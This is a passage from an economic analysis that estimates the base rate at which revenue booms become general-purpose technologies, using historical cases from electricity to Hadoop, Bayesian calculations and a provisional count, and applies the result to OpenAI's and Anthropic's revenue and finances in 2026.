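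Studies of many technologies support the first two features, while the rest depend mainly on the nine cases, so the drop in evidence between the second and third rows is larger than it looks. Falling cost might rank higher if someone measured it for hundreds of technologies, as Kalyani and colleagues did for jobs.

Sellers' accounts don't record what customers invent, so an investor in 2010 could have learned more about those inventions from the research jobs that banks, hospitals and factories were advertising.

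## Estimating how often a revenue boom becomes a general-purpose technology

Of the nine booms compared so far, six were included because they failed and three (electricity, computers and the internet) because they are famous successes. The 33% success rate among them is therefore not a base rate. To estimate how often booms succeed, a researcher has to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out.

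### A procedure for counting booms

1. Choose what to count. A technology can transform the economy while many of the companies selling it fail. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, describe the online toy shop eToys, whose chief executive claimed that revenue was growing by 40% a month. Investors valued it at $7.7 billion in February 2000, and it closed in March 2001. A count of companies would include eToys as a failure, while a count of technologies would include the internet as a success.

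2. Fix an entry rule that uses only information available at the time. "Annual sales at least quadrupled within three years" is such a rule. "There was a bubble" is not, because it takes a crash to identify one. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) presents a model in which bubbles in the shares of innovative firms are visible afterwards but impossible to predict.

3. List every case that meets the rule, using sources compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, such as old trade directories and order books. Gill did something similar for expert systems by starting from a 1987 catalogue and tracing what had become of the entries.

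4. Set an outcome test and a date. Companies began buying computers in 1951, but the clearest gains in American productivity came in the mid-1990s. A thirty-year deadline would count computers as a failure, and a fifty-year deadline would count them as a success.

5. Mark the undecided cases, and calculate the result with all of them as failures and again with all of them as successes. Simply leaving them out can bias the answer. A product that disappears from the shops is a clear failure within a few years, but one that is slowly changing the economy may take decades to show up in the statistics. Recent failures are therefore easier to count than recent successes.

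The entry rule also determines which disappointments count. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the US government had spent more than $30 billion on nuclear fusion research, which had produced no electricity for sale. Nanotechnology had received more than $20 billion of government support, and a 2001 forecast put its market at $1 trillion by 2015. By about 2019, the market for its two most-hyped materials was far below $5 billion. Both are good evidence about hype, but neither had a sales boom, so they can't be used to estimate how often such booms lead to transformation.

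### Correcting for missing failures

Even a careful list will probably miss some failures, because people write fewer histories of products that nobody remembers. If a researcher can estimate what share of the cases is missing, the correction is simple:

True share of successes = (S / a) / (S / a + F / b)

Here S and F are the numbers of successes and failures on the list, a is the fraction of all successes that the list includes, and b is the fraction of all failures.

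Suppose a list has 5 successes and 10 failures, which gives a success rate of 5 in 15, or 33%. If the list includes every success but only half of the failures, there were 20 failures in all, and the true rate is 5 in 25, or 20%.

The hard part is estimating b. One way is to find an independent list from the time, such as the exhibitors at an old trade fair, and check how many of its failures appear in history books. If 20 of the technologies at the fair failed and 10 of those appear in the books, b is about 0.5. This works only if the fair's failures were typical. If the technologies with the biggest stands were also the ones historians remembered, the true b would be lower.

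Successes can be forgotten too. Of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, 55% were still active at least two years after the stock market's low point in September 2002, according to strategy+business. In a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999, 48% survived for five years. Yet most people assume that nearly all dot-com companies failed. Spectacular failures like eToys made better stories than small companies that carried on. If the list of 15 had included every failure but only half of the successes, the true success rate would be 10 in 20, or 50%.

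### How much a dozen cases can tell

Suppose a researcher follows the procedure perfectly and finds 12 booms, of which 3 led to transformation. The observed rate is 25%, but a dozen cases can easily give a misleading result by chance.

A common way to measure this uncertainty is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the average estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2). For 3 successes in 12 cases, that is 4/14, or about 29%. This is slightly higher than the observed 25% because the prior has an average of 50%, which still affects the estimate when there are few cases.

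The full result is a beta probability distribution with parameters 4 and 10. Its middle 95% runs from about 9% to 54%, so the data fit reasonably well with a success rate anywhere from one boom in eleven to slightly more than half.

More cases would narrow the interval only slowly. With 30 successes in 120 cases, it would still run from about 18% to 33%. This calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Fibre-optic networks and online shops both boomed in the late 1990s because of the internet, so counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

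### What counterexamples do in Bayes' rule

Counting booms and checking their outcomes is the direct method. Bayes' rule offers an indirect one, which starts with all technologies, whether or not they boomed:

P(T | B) = P(B | T) × P(T) / [P(B | T) × P(T) + P(B | not T) × P(not T)]

T means that a technology is transformative, and B means that it has a revenue boom. P(T | B) is the chance that a technology that has had a boom is transformative, and P(B | T) is the chance that a transformative technology has a boom.

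The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies will prove transformative, and 80 of those 100 have a revenue boom. The share of booming technologies that prove transformative then depends on how many of the other 900 also have a boom.

| | If 10% of the others boom | If 30% of the others boom |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative technologies with a boom | 80 | 80 |
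| Other technologies with a boom | 90 | 270 |
| Chance that a technology with a boom is transformative | 80 in 170, or 47% | 80 in 350, or 23% |

Nuclear power, Hadoop and the other counterexamples belong in the second row. Each one raises the estimate of how often non-transformative technologies boom, which lowers the final percentage. But a boom is still evidence for transformation in both columns, because it raises the chance from 10% to 47% or 23%. A boom would provide no evidence only if the other technologies also boomed 80% of the time.

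Filling in that row requires not only a list of counterexamples but also a count of the technologies that neither boomed nor changed the economy, which hardly anyone writes about. If six of 60 technologies that were never transformative had booms, the rate would be 10%, but if it were six of 20, the rate would be 30%.

A single new counterexample usually makes little difference to the estimate. If a researcher had studied 50 technologies that were never transformative and found booms in five, discovering a boom in one more of the 50 would raise the rate from 10% to 12%. This would lower the chance that a booming technology is transformative from 47% to 43%.

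The prior and the boom rates must also describe the same pool of technologies. If the pool included every minor invention, perhaps only 1% would be transformative, and keeping the other numbers from the first column would give an answer of 7%. But most minor inventions never boom, so the 10% boom rate for non-transformative technologies would be too high. If that rate were only 2%, the answer would be 29%.

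### Goldfarb and Kirsch's 88 technologies

The most useful existing list comes from *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Brent Goldfarb (not the Avi Goldfarb of the job-advertisement study) and Kirsch. They studied why some new technologies lead to stock-market bubbles and others don't. Earlier research had mostly looked at bubbles that happened, so they also included technologies that never had one.

They looked for speculation in each of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, using a list drawn from research on long waves in the economy. They used these cases to identify four factors that make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how anyone will make money, companies whose fortunes depend on the technology, a persuasive story about its future, and inexperienced investors. They then tested this framework, without changing it, on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, personal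 computers and keyhole surgery.

Most comparisons of booms don't test their rules on new cases. The list can't supply the base rate, because the researchers chose innovations that historians already considered important. At best, it helps estimate P(B | T), how often important technologies have booms. It provides little evidence about P(B | not T), how often other technologies have them, which is the probability that the counterexamples bear on.

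Goldfarb and Kirsch also measured a different outcome, stock-market bubbles. A bubble needs shares that people can buy, so a technology can sell very well without one. They found booms and busts in radio but no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. The laser did not cause a boom and bust in share prices either.

If share prices determined which technologies entered the sample, electric arc lighting would be included in Britain but excluded in the United States, because their stock markets differed. The same Brush lighting system attracted investors in Cleveland and London around 1880. In Cleveland, local businessmen who knew the inventor supplied most of the money, and their shares rarely changed hands. The London exchange was much easier for small investors to use and let them settle their accounts every two weeks, so they could buy shares they couldn't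 yet afford. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and shares in the British Brush company fell sharply in May.

Some cases are hard to classify even with good records. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that shares in the National Bell Telephone Company sold for $50 in mid-1879 and $600 a few months later, after the company settled a dispute with its main competitor. In the next few years, shares in its successor doubled and then fell by half. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether this was a bubble, since few ordinary people could buy the early shares and the settlement had given investors a good reason to pay more.

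*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and Armstrong, 2018) tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 for bubbles in the shares of the companies behind them. The results are useful for checking how often important innovations attract speculation. They are a limited source of base rates for how often a revenue boom becomes a general-purpose technology, because the sample includes only major innovations.

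### Mullany's review of Gartner's charts

The technologies in the job-advertisement rankings came from the hype-cycle charts that Gartner, a technology research company, has published every year since 1995. Each chart places new technologies on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs gradually as businesses find practical uses. The charts are attractive for estimating a base rate because Gartner chose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out.

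*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews two decades of hype cycle charts. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped remarking on it, and emergent computing, which most people have forgotten. It also included speech recognition, which seemed nearly ready but took decades longer. Speech recognition would have looked like a failure in a count that ended in 2005.

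According to Icon Ventures' summary, Mullany concluded that Gartner's predictions have held up "not that well". He came to believe that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve at all, and that people think it does because they remember the ones that recovered. Some entries vanished from later charts without explanation. Smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the upward slope, as if they had been through the peak and the trough. The charts are therefore an incomplete record of both early successes and failures.

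Gartner acknowledges that some technologies "fall off along the way". The larger problem here is that the height of the curve represents expectations, which can move in the opposite direction from revenue. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI was past its peak, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue roughly tripled that year and more than quadrupled the next, according to You and Bye.

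The charts would still make a good starting list. A researcher could take every technology from the first ten years of charts, find its early sales, keep those that met the entry rule, and follow them to the present. Mullany's review doesn't provide early sales figures.

### Evidence from company growth

The data on companies are much better. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compared OpenAI's plans with the sales of American public companies from 1950 to 2024. In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year for five years.

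Mauboussin and Callahan found 18,897 five-year periods in which a company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Sales grew by an average of 7% a year, and no company came close to the projected 108%, which is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. They warn that real growth rates don't follow a normal distribution, so the projection is less improbable than it would be under one. About one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year, which would almost never happen if growth were normally distributed.

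They also explain what to do when a base rate is zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, so a forecaster needs a small positive number instead. One option is the formula used above for 3 successes in 12, which becomes 1 / (N + 2) after N tries with no successes. Another is 3 / N, which is a reasonable upper limit because an event with that probability has about a 5% chance of never occurring in N independent tries.

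With 18,897 periods, the upper limit is 0.016%. But the periods aren't independent, because they came from only 2,229 companies, and a company's growth from 2001 to 2006 overlaps heavily with its growth from 2002 to 2007. Counting each company once gives a limit of 0.13%, which is still very low.

Mauboussin and Callahan treated these figures as a starting point. They thought OpenAI's odds were better than the base rate because people had adopted ChatGPT unusually fast and its sales were already growing faster than the plan required. But they also noted that many users don't pay and that growth usually slows as companies get larger. The base rate for 2025 to 2030 was just as discouraging. OpenAI's plan to grow from about $13 billion to $200 billion required growth of 73% a year, and no company that began with at least $6.5 billion in sales had achieved that.

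Burnham (2025), writing for Epoch AI, looked for companies that had gone from less than $1 billion in annual revenue to more than $10 billion within three years, and found four, including the vaccine maker Moderna. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch AI also found only seven American companies in fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Moderna and Cheniere Energy, which exports natural gas, passed $10 billion quickly but had not reached $40 billion.

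OpenAI has so far grown much faster than would be expected from these precedents. Growth of 108% a year from 2024 would have given it revenue of about $16 billion in 2026, but its run rate had passed $40 billion by August. It now needs to grow by roughly 55% a year to reach $145 billion in 2029. Anthropic has grown even faster. Neither company has completed the five years, so the base rate isn't refuted, but a forecast based on it would have been badly wrong about the first two years.

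Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up to Mauboussin and Callahan's report, emphasises that the historical record does not rule out OpenAI's projected growth. It also notes that most companies with the fastest sales growth since 1950 grew mainly by acquisition. Sustained growth like OpenAI's from a company's own products is therefore even rarer than the figures suggest.

### Why companies are not technologies

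Moderna is a good example of why a company's sales boom shouldn't be treated as a boom for the technology behind it. Its revenue rose from $803 million in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, when it began selling its Covid-19 vaccine in large quantities, then fell to $3.2 billion by 2024. The vaccine worked, but most people no longer wanted regular doses once the emergency had passed. Messenger RNA, the molecule the vaccine uses to give cells instructions, might still lead to treatments for cancer and other diseases, but that can't be predicted from Moderna's sales.

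A company can also grow by taking customers from rivals or merging with them, neither of which makes the technology more widely used. Conversely, because hundreds of firms made electric motors, factories could adopt them rapidly without any one manufacturer setting a growth record.

The outcomes also differ. Mauboussin and Callahan asked whether fast-growing companies would keep growing, not whether their products changed other industries. Tesla and Meta both reached $100 billion in revenue, but that doesn't make electric cars and social media general-purpose technologies. Company records are most useful for judging whether a revenue forecast is plausible, and the base rate for technologies has to be counted separately.

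### A provisional count

The cases in the earlier sections and some well-known booms allow a rough count. Under the strict rule, a technology enters the count if its annual sales, use or firm orders at least quadrupled within about three years and prominent people at the time expected it to change many industries. The loose rule drops the condition about expectations and also accepts a surge of investment.

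A technology counts as transformative if it measurably raised output or productivity across many industries within fifty years. It counts as a failure if fifty years have passed without such an effect, or if something else has mostly replaced it. The remaining cases are undecided.

| Technology | Evidence of a boom | Entry rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's first New York station supplied 400 lamps in 1882 and over 10,000 in 1884 | Strict | Transformative |
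| Cars | American makers sold 43,000 in 1907 and 181,000 in 1910 | Strict | Transformative |
| Computers | The United States had a handful in 1951 and roughly 250 in 1955 | Strict | Transformative |
| Internet | Amazon's sales rose from $16 million in 1996 to $610 million in 1998 | Strict | Transformative |
| US nuclear power | Utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967 | Strict | Failure |
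| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Symbolics passed $100 million in revenue within five years of its first sale | Strict | Failure |
| Hadoop | Hortonworks' revenue rose elevenfold in under three years | Strict | Failure |
| Cryptocurrency | Coinbase's revenue rose 54-fold in 2017 | Strict | Undecided |
| Virtual reality | Reality Labs' revenue rose 4.5-fold from 2019 to 2021 | Strict | Undecided |
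| Smartphones | Apple sold 1.4 million iPhones in fiscal 2007 and 20.7 million in fiscal 2009 | Strict | Undecided |
| Railways | British investors poured money into new lines in the 1840s | Loose only | Transformative |
| Bicycles | Investors rushed into British bicycle companies in 1896 | Loose only | Failure |
| Radio | American sales rose from $60 million in 1922 to $358 million in 1924 | Loose only | Failure |
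| Television | American makers produced under 200,000 sets in 1947 and over 7 million in 1950 | Loose only | Failure |
| 3D television | Shipments rose from 2.3 million in 2010 to 41 million in 2012 | Loose only | Failure |
| Messenger RNA vaccines | Moderna's revenue rose 23-fold in 2021 | Loose only | Undecided |

"Failure" here means only that the technology did not transform the economy. Radio and television still changed how people spent their evenings.

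Every technology that meets the strict rule also meets the loose one, so the loose rule covers all sixteen. The table below gives the success rate under each rule, first as counted and then assuming that the list includes every success but only half of the failures.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative / failure / undecided | 4 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 7 / 4 |
| Success rate if all undecided cases fail | 40% | 31% |
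| Success rate among decided cases | 57% | 42% |
| Success rate if all undecided cases succeed | 70% | 56% |
| The same three rates with half of failures missing | 25%, 40%, 54% | 19%, 26%, 39% |

The corrected results suggest, provisionally, that between 19% and 54% of revenue booms lead to a general-purpose technology. This range accounts for different entry rules and the undecided cases, but not for chance. Under the loose rule, 5 of the 12 decided cases succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 68% by the method used earlier, before any correction for missing failures.

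Some classifications are debatable. *The Bubble Triangle*, a history of financial bubbles, includes bicycles among the transformative technologies associated with bubbles. Counting bicycles as transformative would raise the loose rate among decided cases from 42% to 50%. Treating Hadoop as part of the continuing growth of data analysis would make it undecided and raise the strict rate from 57% to 67%. Fibre optics is not on the list because its 1990s boom was part of the internet boom.

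The assumption that half of the failures are missing matters more than any of these choices. If the list includes only one failure in four, the bottom of the range falls from 19% to about 10%. Failures may also be overrepresented, because six of the sixteen cases come from a deliberate search for booms that disappointed. The successes have a similar problem, since everyone already knew about electricity and the internet.

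The strict rule's second condition is especially vulnerable to hindsight. Historians have looked for people in the 1880s who predicted that electricity would change everything, so those predictions are much easier to find than similar ones about machines that were later forgotten. A better count would take forecasts from a fixed set of old magazines and follow every technology they mentioned, including those now forgotten.

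## What the comparison implies for AI revenue in 2026

Frontier AI easily meets the strict entry rule. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026, and long before then prominent people expected AI to change many industries. The provisional base rate of 19% to 54% is therefore a reasonable starting point. The companies' accounts, their customers and their models' abilities give reasons to depart from that range.

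### Revenue and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

You and Bye put the combined run rate at about $105 billion in August 2026. Newer figures add up to about $131 billion. The table is in billions of dollars and draws on Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*; Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; and Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

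| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Growth between the two | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | −10.9 | +2.5 |
| Latest run rate | about 50 (end of September) | 81 (end of October) |

Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from the different ways the two companies count sales through cloud platforms. If platforms handled 30% of Anthropic's sales and kept a fifth of the price, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's quarterly revenue from $17 billion to about $16 billion, which would still be well ahead of OpenAI's.

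Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out staff share awards and the cost of matching its employees' charitable donations. With those included, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge unrelated to what customers paid. The charge arose because investors held notes that they could convert into Anthropic shares, and those notes became more valuable as the company did.

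OpenAI's losses are more like those of companies in earlier booms. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $1.41 at Hortonworks up to 2017 and more than $9 at Reality Labs.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its run rate is harder to interpret because the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12. With $5.5 billion of usage fees and $0.8 billion of subscriptions, for example, the run rate would be about $81 billion, and a 10% drop in usage over the next 28 days would lower it by about $7 billion. Anthropic's actual run rate rose 9% over August and September, from a reported $65 billion, and then 14% in October alone.

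The two companies' combined run rate grew by about a quarter in the three months after the August estimate. At that pace it would grow 2.4-fold in a year, which is very fast but no longer tripling. OpenAI may now be growing more slowly than that. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that the company is missing its internal targets and has struggled to increase sales since September.

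### Who pays, and with whose money

Businesses provide most of the revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was usage fees from business customers. Businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue rose above half in the third quarter, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. Few of these customers can be research laboratories spending defence grants, as many buyers of Lisp machines were.

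Some of the money does come from investors, indirectly. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, part of Anthropic's revenue depended on venture capital, since Cursor's maker had raised a lot of it. But Anthropic's 2025 revenue was less than $5 billion, so these two customers spent little that year compared with Anthropic's sales now.

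Anthropic also charges its customers much more than it spends to serve them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion running its models for them, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The makers of turnkey reactors, by contrast, lost money on the plants themselves. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research, and it can't stop that spending for long without falling behind its rivals. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used little of its investors' money.

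### Suppliers that finance their customers

Many of those investors also sell Anthropic computing power. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. When Anthropic went public in November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD agreed to invest $26 billion. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a private placement of the same size in its $107.3 billion total. Underwriters then bought another 147 million shares, which brought sales to the public to $93.5 billion at the price Anthropic (2026) announced.

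Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $8 billion in revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. The deal adds nothing to the developer's revenue. Supplier finance can therefore inflate the sales of chip makers and cloud companies, but it does little to inflate the two developers' $131 billion run rate. It inflates that run rate only when suppliers also buy AI from the developers they invest in, as some do.

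The greater risk is Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895 billion, mostly for computing, with $70 billion due within a year. In June 2026 its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has to buy computing power before it knows how much customers will want, which is the closest parallel with the reactor boom. Utilities ordered plants years ahead to meet forecast demand and cancelled about half of them when demand fell short. Anthropic told investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. It can put a new data centre to use sooner than a utility could a reactor, and it can use spare computers for research. But unlike the utilities, it has no regulated monopoly that would let it charge customers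 for its mistakes.

### How AI scores on the ranked features

**Inventions by users.** A general-purpose technology must lead its users to invent things with it, and Cursor is an example. A company other than the model's developer built a new product around a language model, which then increased demand for the model. Most of the clear examples are in software. Machine learning's high ranking in the job-advertisement study is weaker evidence, because those jobs mostly involved older methods. The advertisements show that many industries wanted to invent things with machine learning, but not that they have succeeded with language models.

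Coding has driven much of Anthropic's recent growth, though businesses also use its models for accounting and other office work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had 54% of the business market for AI coding, and warned that revenue could shrink if that market levelled off before other uses grew. PitchBook put Claude Code's annual revenue at $2.5 billion, but that figure is now well out of date and excludes other companies' coding tools that run on Claude.

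Early revenue concentrated in one use is a weaker sign that a technology won't become transformative than it seems. Electricity's early revenue came mostly from lighting and trams. Coding is also an unusual first market because other industries run on software. If a bank can write a program for a tenth of the previous cost, it may automate work that was never worth automating before. That spending would appear as coding revenue, even though it improved the bank's operations.

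AI prices have fallen sharply and are still falling. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 for its GPT-4 model to read a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents, 200 times less, for GPT-4o mini, which chat users preferred to the original GPT-4 in blind comparisons. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, or a little over 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively.

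Customers who pay for AI by usage soon stop paying if they lose interest, so AI revenue is much better evidence of use than sales of 3D televisions or headsets. It is still imperfect evidence of benefit, because failed work can also raise revenue. An AI agent that needs three attempts to fix a program costs its user about three times as much as one that succeeds the first time.

Tools like Cursor let users switch between models from several developers, and PitchBook notes that models anyone can download have narrowed the quality gap with proprietary ones. These substitutes threaten Anthropic and OpenAI more than they threaten demand for AI, much as cloud services replaced Hadoop without reducing demand for data analysis.

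| Rank | Feature | AI in late 2026 | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventions by users in many industries | Clear in software, uncertain elsewhere | Electricity before factories redesigned their work |
| 2 | Number of industries served | Many, with spending concentrated in coding | The internet in 2000 |
| 3 | Falling unit cost | Strong | Computers |
| 4 | Repeat use | Strong | Electricity sold by the meter |
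| 5 | No cheaper substitute | Strong for AI, weak for each developer | Hadoop |
| 6 | Customers paying from their own budgets | Mostly | IBM's early rentals |
| 7 | Large share of GDP | Large for its age | Nuclear power |
| 8 | No crash at the end | Too early to tell | – |

None of the failed booms in the earlier comparison did as well as language models on repeat use, cost and breadth together. Hadoop comes closest, but its customers needed scarce engineers before they got anything from it, while a company can start using a language model in an afternoon.

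### AI revenue as a share of the economy

World output is about $120 trillion a year. The table shows AI and the earlier booms as shares of world output, with the American reactor orders converted from a share of US GDP. The estimate for the whole generative AI market comes from the research firm Exponential View, which You and Bye cite.

| Boom | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor orders, 1973 | $18 billion | 0.4%, or 0.05% a year over eight years |
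| 3D televisions, 2012 | $37 billion | 0.05% |
| Coinbase and bitcoin mining, 2021 | $24 billion | 0.025% |
| Hadoop, 2017 | $800 million | 0.001% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | $131 billion run rate | 0.11% |
| All generative AI, August 2026 | nearly $200 billion run rate | 0.17% |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895 billion | 0.75% |

Relative to the world economy, AI revenue is already at least twice as large as annual spending in any of the failed booms. Anthropic's commitments alone are nearly twice as large, by the same measure, as American utilities' orders in their best year, although the commitments built up over a longer period. The size of a boom is a weak guide to whether the technology will be transformative, but a better guide to how much damage a collapse would do.

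### What would keep the revenue growing?

You and Bye's case for watching revenue depends on what is driving that revenue. They distinguish progress, in which better models can do more kinds of work, from diffusion, in which more people adopt what the models can already do. Diffusion follows an S-shaped curve. Growth is fast while most potential users haven't yet adopted the product and slows as fewer of them remain.

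OpenAI went through one such curve after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its revenue was $28 million that year and reached an annual rate of about $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed, and revenue tripled in 2024. You and Bye think the surge of 2026 may be another curve, which began when coding agents became reliable enough for serious work around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Anthropic's slower third quarter fits that account. Revenue could still triple again if a later model opened another large market, such as most office work.

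Sceptics object that past revenue growth does not itself cause further growth, and this applies to any fast-growing business. If a sandwich chain with $4 billion in sales grew by 15% a year, it would outgrow today's US economy in about 65 years, but nobody expects sandwiches to transform the economy, because people expect the chain to run out of customers. The sceptics want an equally concrete reason to think that AI revenue will keep growing, and they point out that a narrow but useful product can earn a lot of money.

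Unlike sandwiches, AI models can do new jobs each year. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much more the models will improve, and researchers can study that more directly than by counting sales.

The cautious forecasts that sceptics prefer have also been poor so far. Epoch AI extrapolated from past growth of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and 10-fold for Anthropic, while warning that such growth often slows. OpenAI reportedly expected about 2.2-fold growth in 2026, and Anthropic expected at most 4-fold. Anthropic's run rate then grew ninefold in ten months, from $9 billion to $81 billion, so the extrapolation was much closer than the company's own forecast.

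Benjamin Todd found the same pattern more widely in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most but expected AI to solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models had solved 94% by September.

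This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI is about to stall. It is weaker evidence about how long the growth will last, because early forecasts for 3D television were also too low, and makers dropped the feature a few years later. Todd's results on mathematics are more informative here than those on revenue, because a boom can inflate sales but not the number of problems a model can solve.

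### Will the revenue last?

The base rate for transformation has little bearing on AI revenue in 2026, because an industry can last for decades without transforming anything. Records of company growth are more relevant. Mauboussin and Callahan found no precedent for the growth OpenAI planned, and growth usually slows as companies get larger.

AI revenue could grow more slowly without collapsing. You and Bye expect it to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many businesses haven't yet adopted the existing ones. They also say that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. At the pace of the last three months, combined revenue would reach about $250 billion a year by then. A fall like that of 3D television is unlikely because businesses pay for AI according to how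 much they use and serving them costs little.

Price competition is the more plausible way for revenue to fall. If the price of a task dropped by 70% while customers doubled their use, revenue would fall by 40%. Developers with huge commitments could fail, while their customers would be better off. Investors need to know whether a particular company's revenue will last, but that doesn't settle whether the technology matters.

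### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

The base rate is most useful here, though it needs adjusting for AI's features. Suppose a future general-purpose technology is five times as likely as a fading boom to have AI's record on use, cost and breadth. By Bayes' rule, a starting estimate of 19% that AI will become a general-purpose technology rises to 54%, and one of 54% rises to 85%. If it is only twice as likely, the estimates rise to 32% and 70%.

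The factor of five is a judgement, but it seems reasonable because each failed boom had a serious weakness that AI lacks, such as rising costs or products that owners left unused. A much larger factor would be hard to justify from these features alone, because inventions by users are the best sign of a general-purpose technology and there is still little evidence of them outside software. AI is therefore more likely than not to be a general-purpose technology, even before considering what the newest models can do.

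Even a trillion-dollar AI industry would not show that the technology is transformative, since it would amount to less than 1% of world output. That depends on how much AI increases the output of the businesses that buy it.

### Is transformation near?

A technology that brought growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would also be a general-purpose technology, so the base rate for general-purpose technologies gives little more than an upper limit on the probability of such growth.

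Current revenue is not much more informative. Suppose customers pay AI developers a fifth of what they would have paid people for the same work. A run rate of $131 billion would then correspond to about $650 billion of human work a year, or roughly 1% of the world's labour income. This is equally consistent with AI that will soon do most jobs and AI that will remain mainly a programming tool. At $3 trillion, the same calculation gives about a quarter of all labour income, which would be strong evidence of transformation, but by then the change would be obvious without revenue figures.

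Direct evidence of what AI can do arrives earlier. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The maintainers of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, certified the proof the next day. That month, OpenAI also released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution was a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, a method businesses use to plan, for example, delivery routes and factory output.

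These results earned their developers almost nothing, but they bear more on the third question than another $10 billion of sales would. The case for transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution depends on AI being able to replace people in most kinds of work, including research that improves technology. Solving problems that the best human researchers had failed to solve is evidence of that ability. Unlike revenue, such results can't come from subsidised prices, an accounting method or customers' mistaken hopes.

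This evidence has limits, however. An AI system can try many approaches to a proof and discard the failures because a computer can check each one, which isn't possible for a business strategy or a new drug. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach for much of the work. Even a brilliant result may have little economic value. Airlines and factories, for example, may gain little from a theoretical improvement in linear programming, because existing methods were already fast in practice. The proofs make a transformation soon considerably more plausible than revenue alone does, but the timing also depends on how well the same abilities carry over to work that is slow, physical or hard to check.

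### Why productivity statistics show so little

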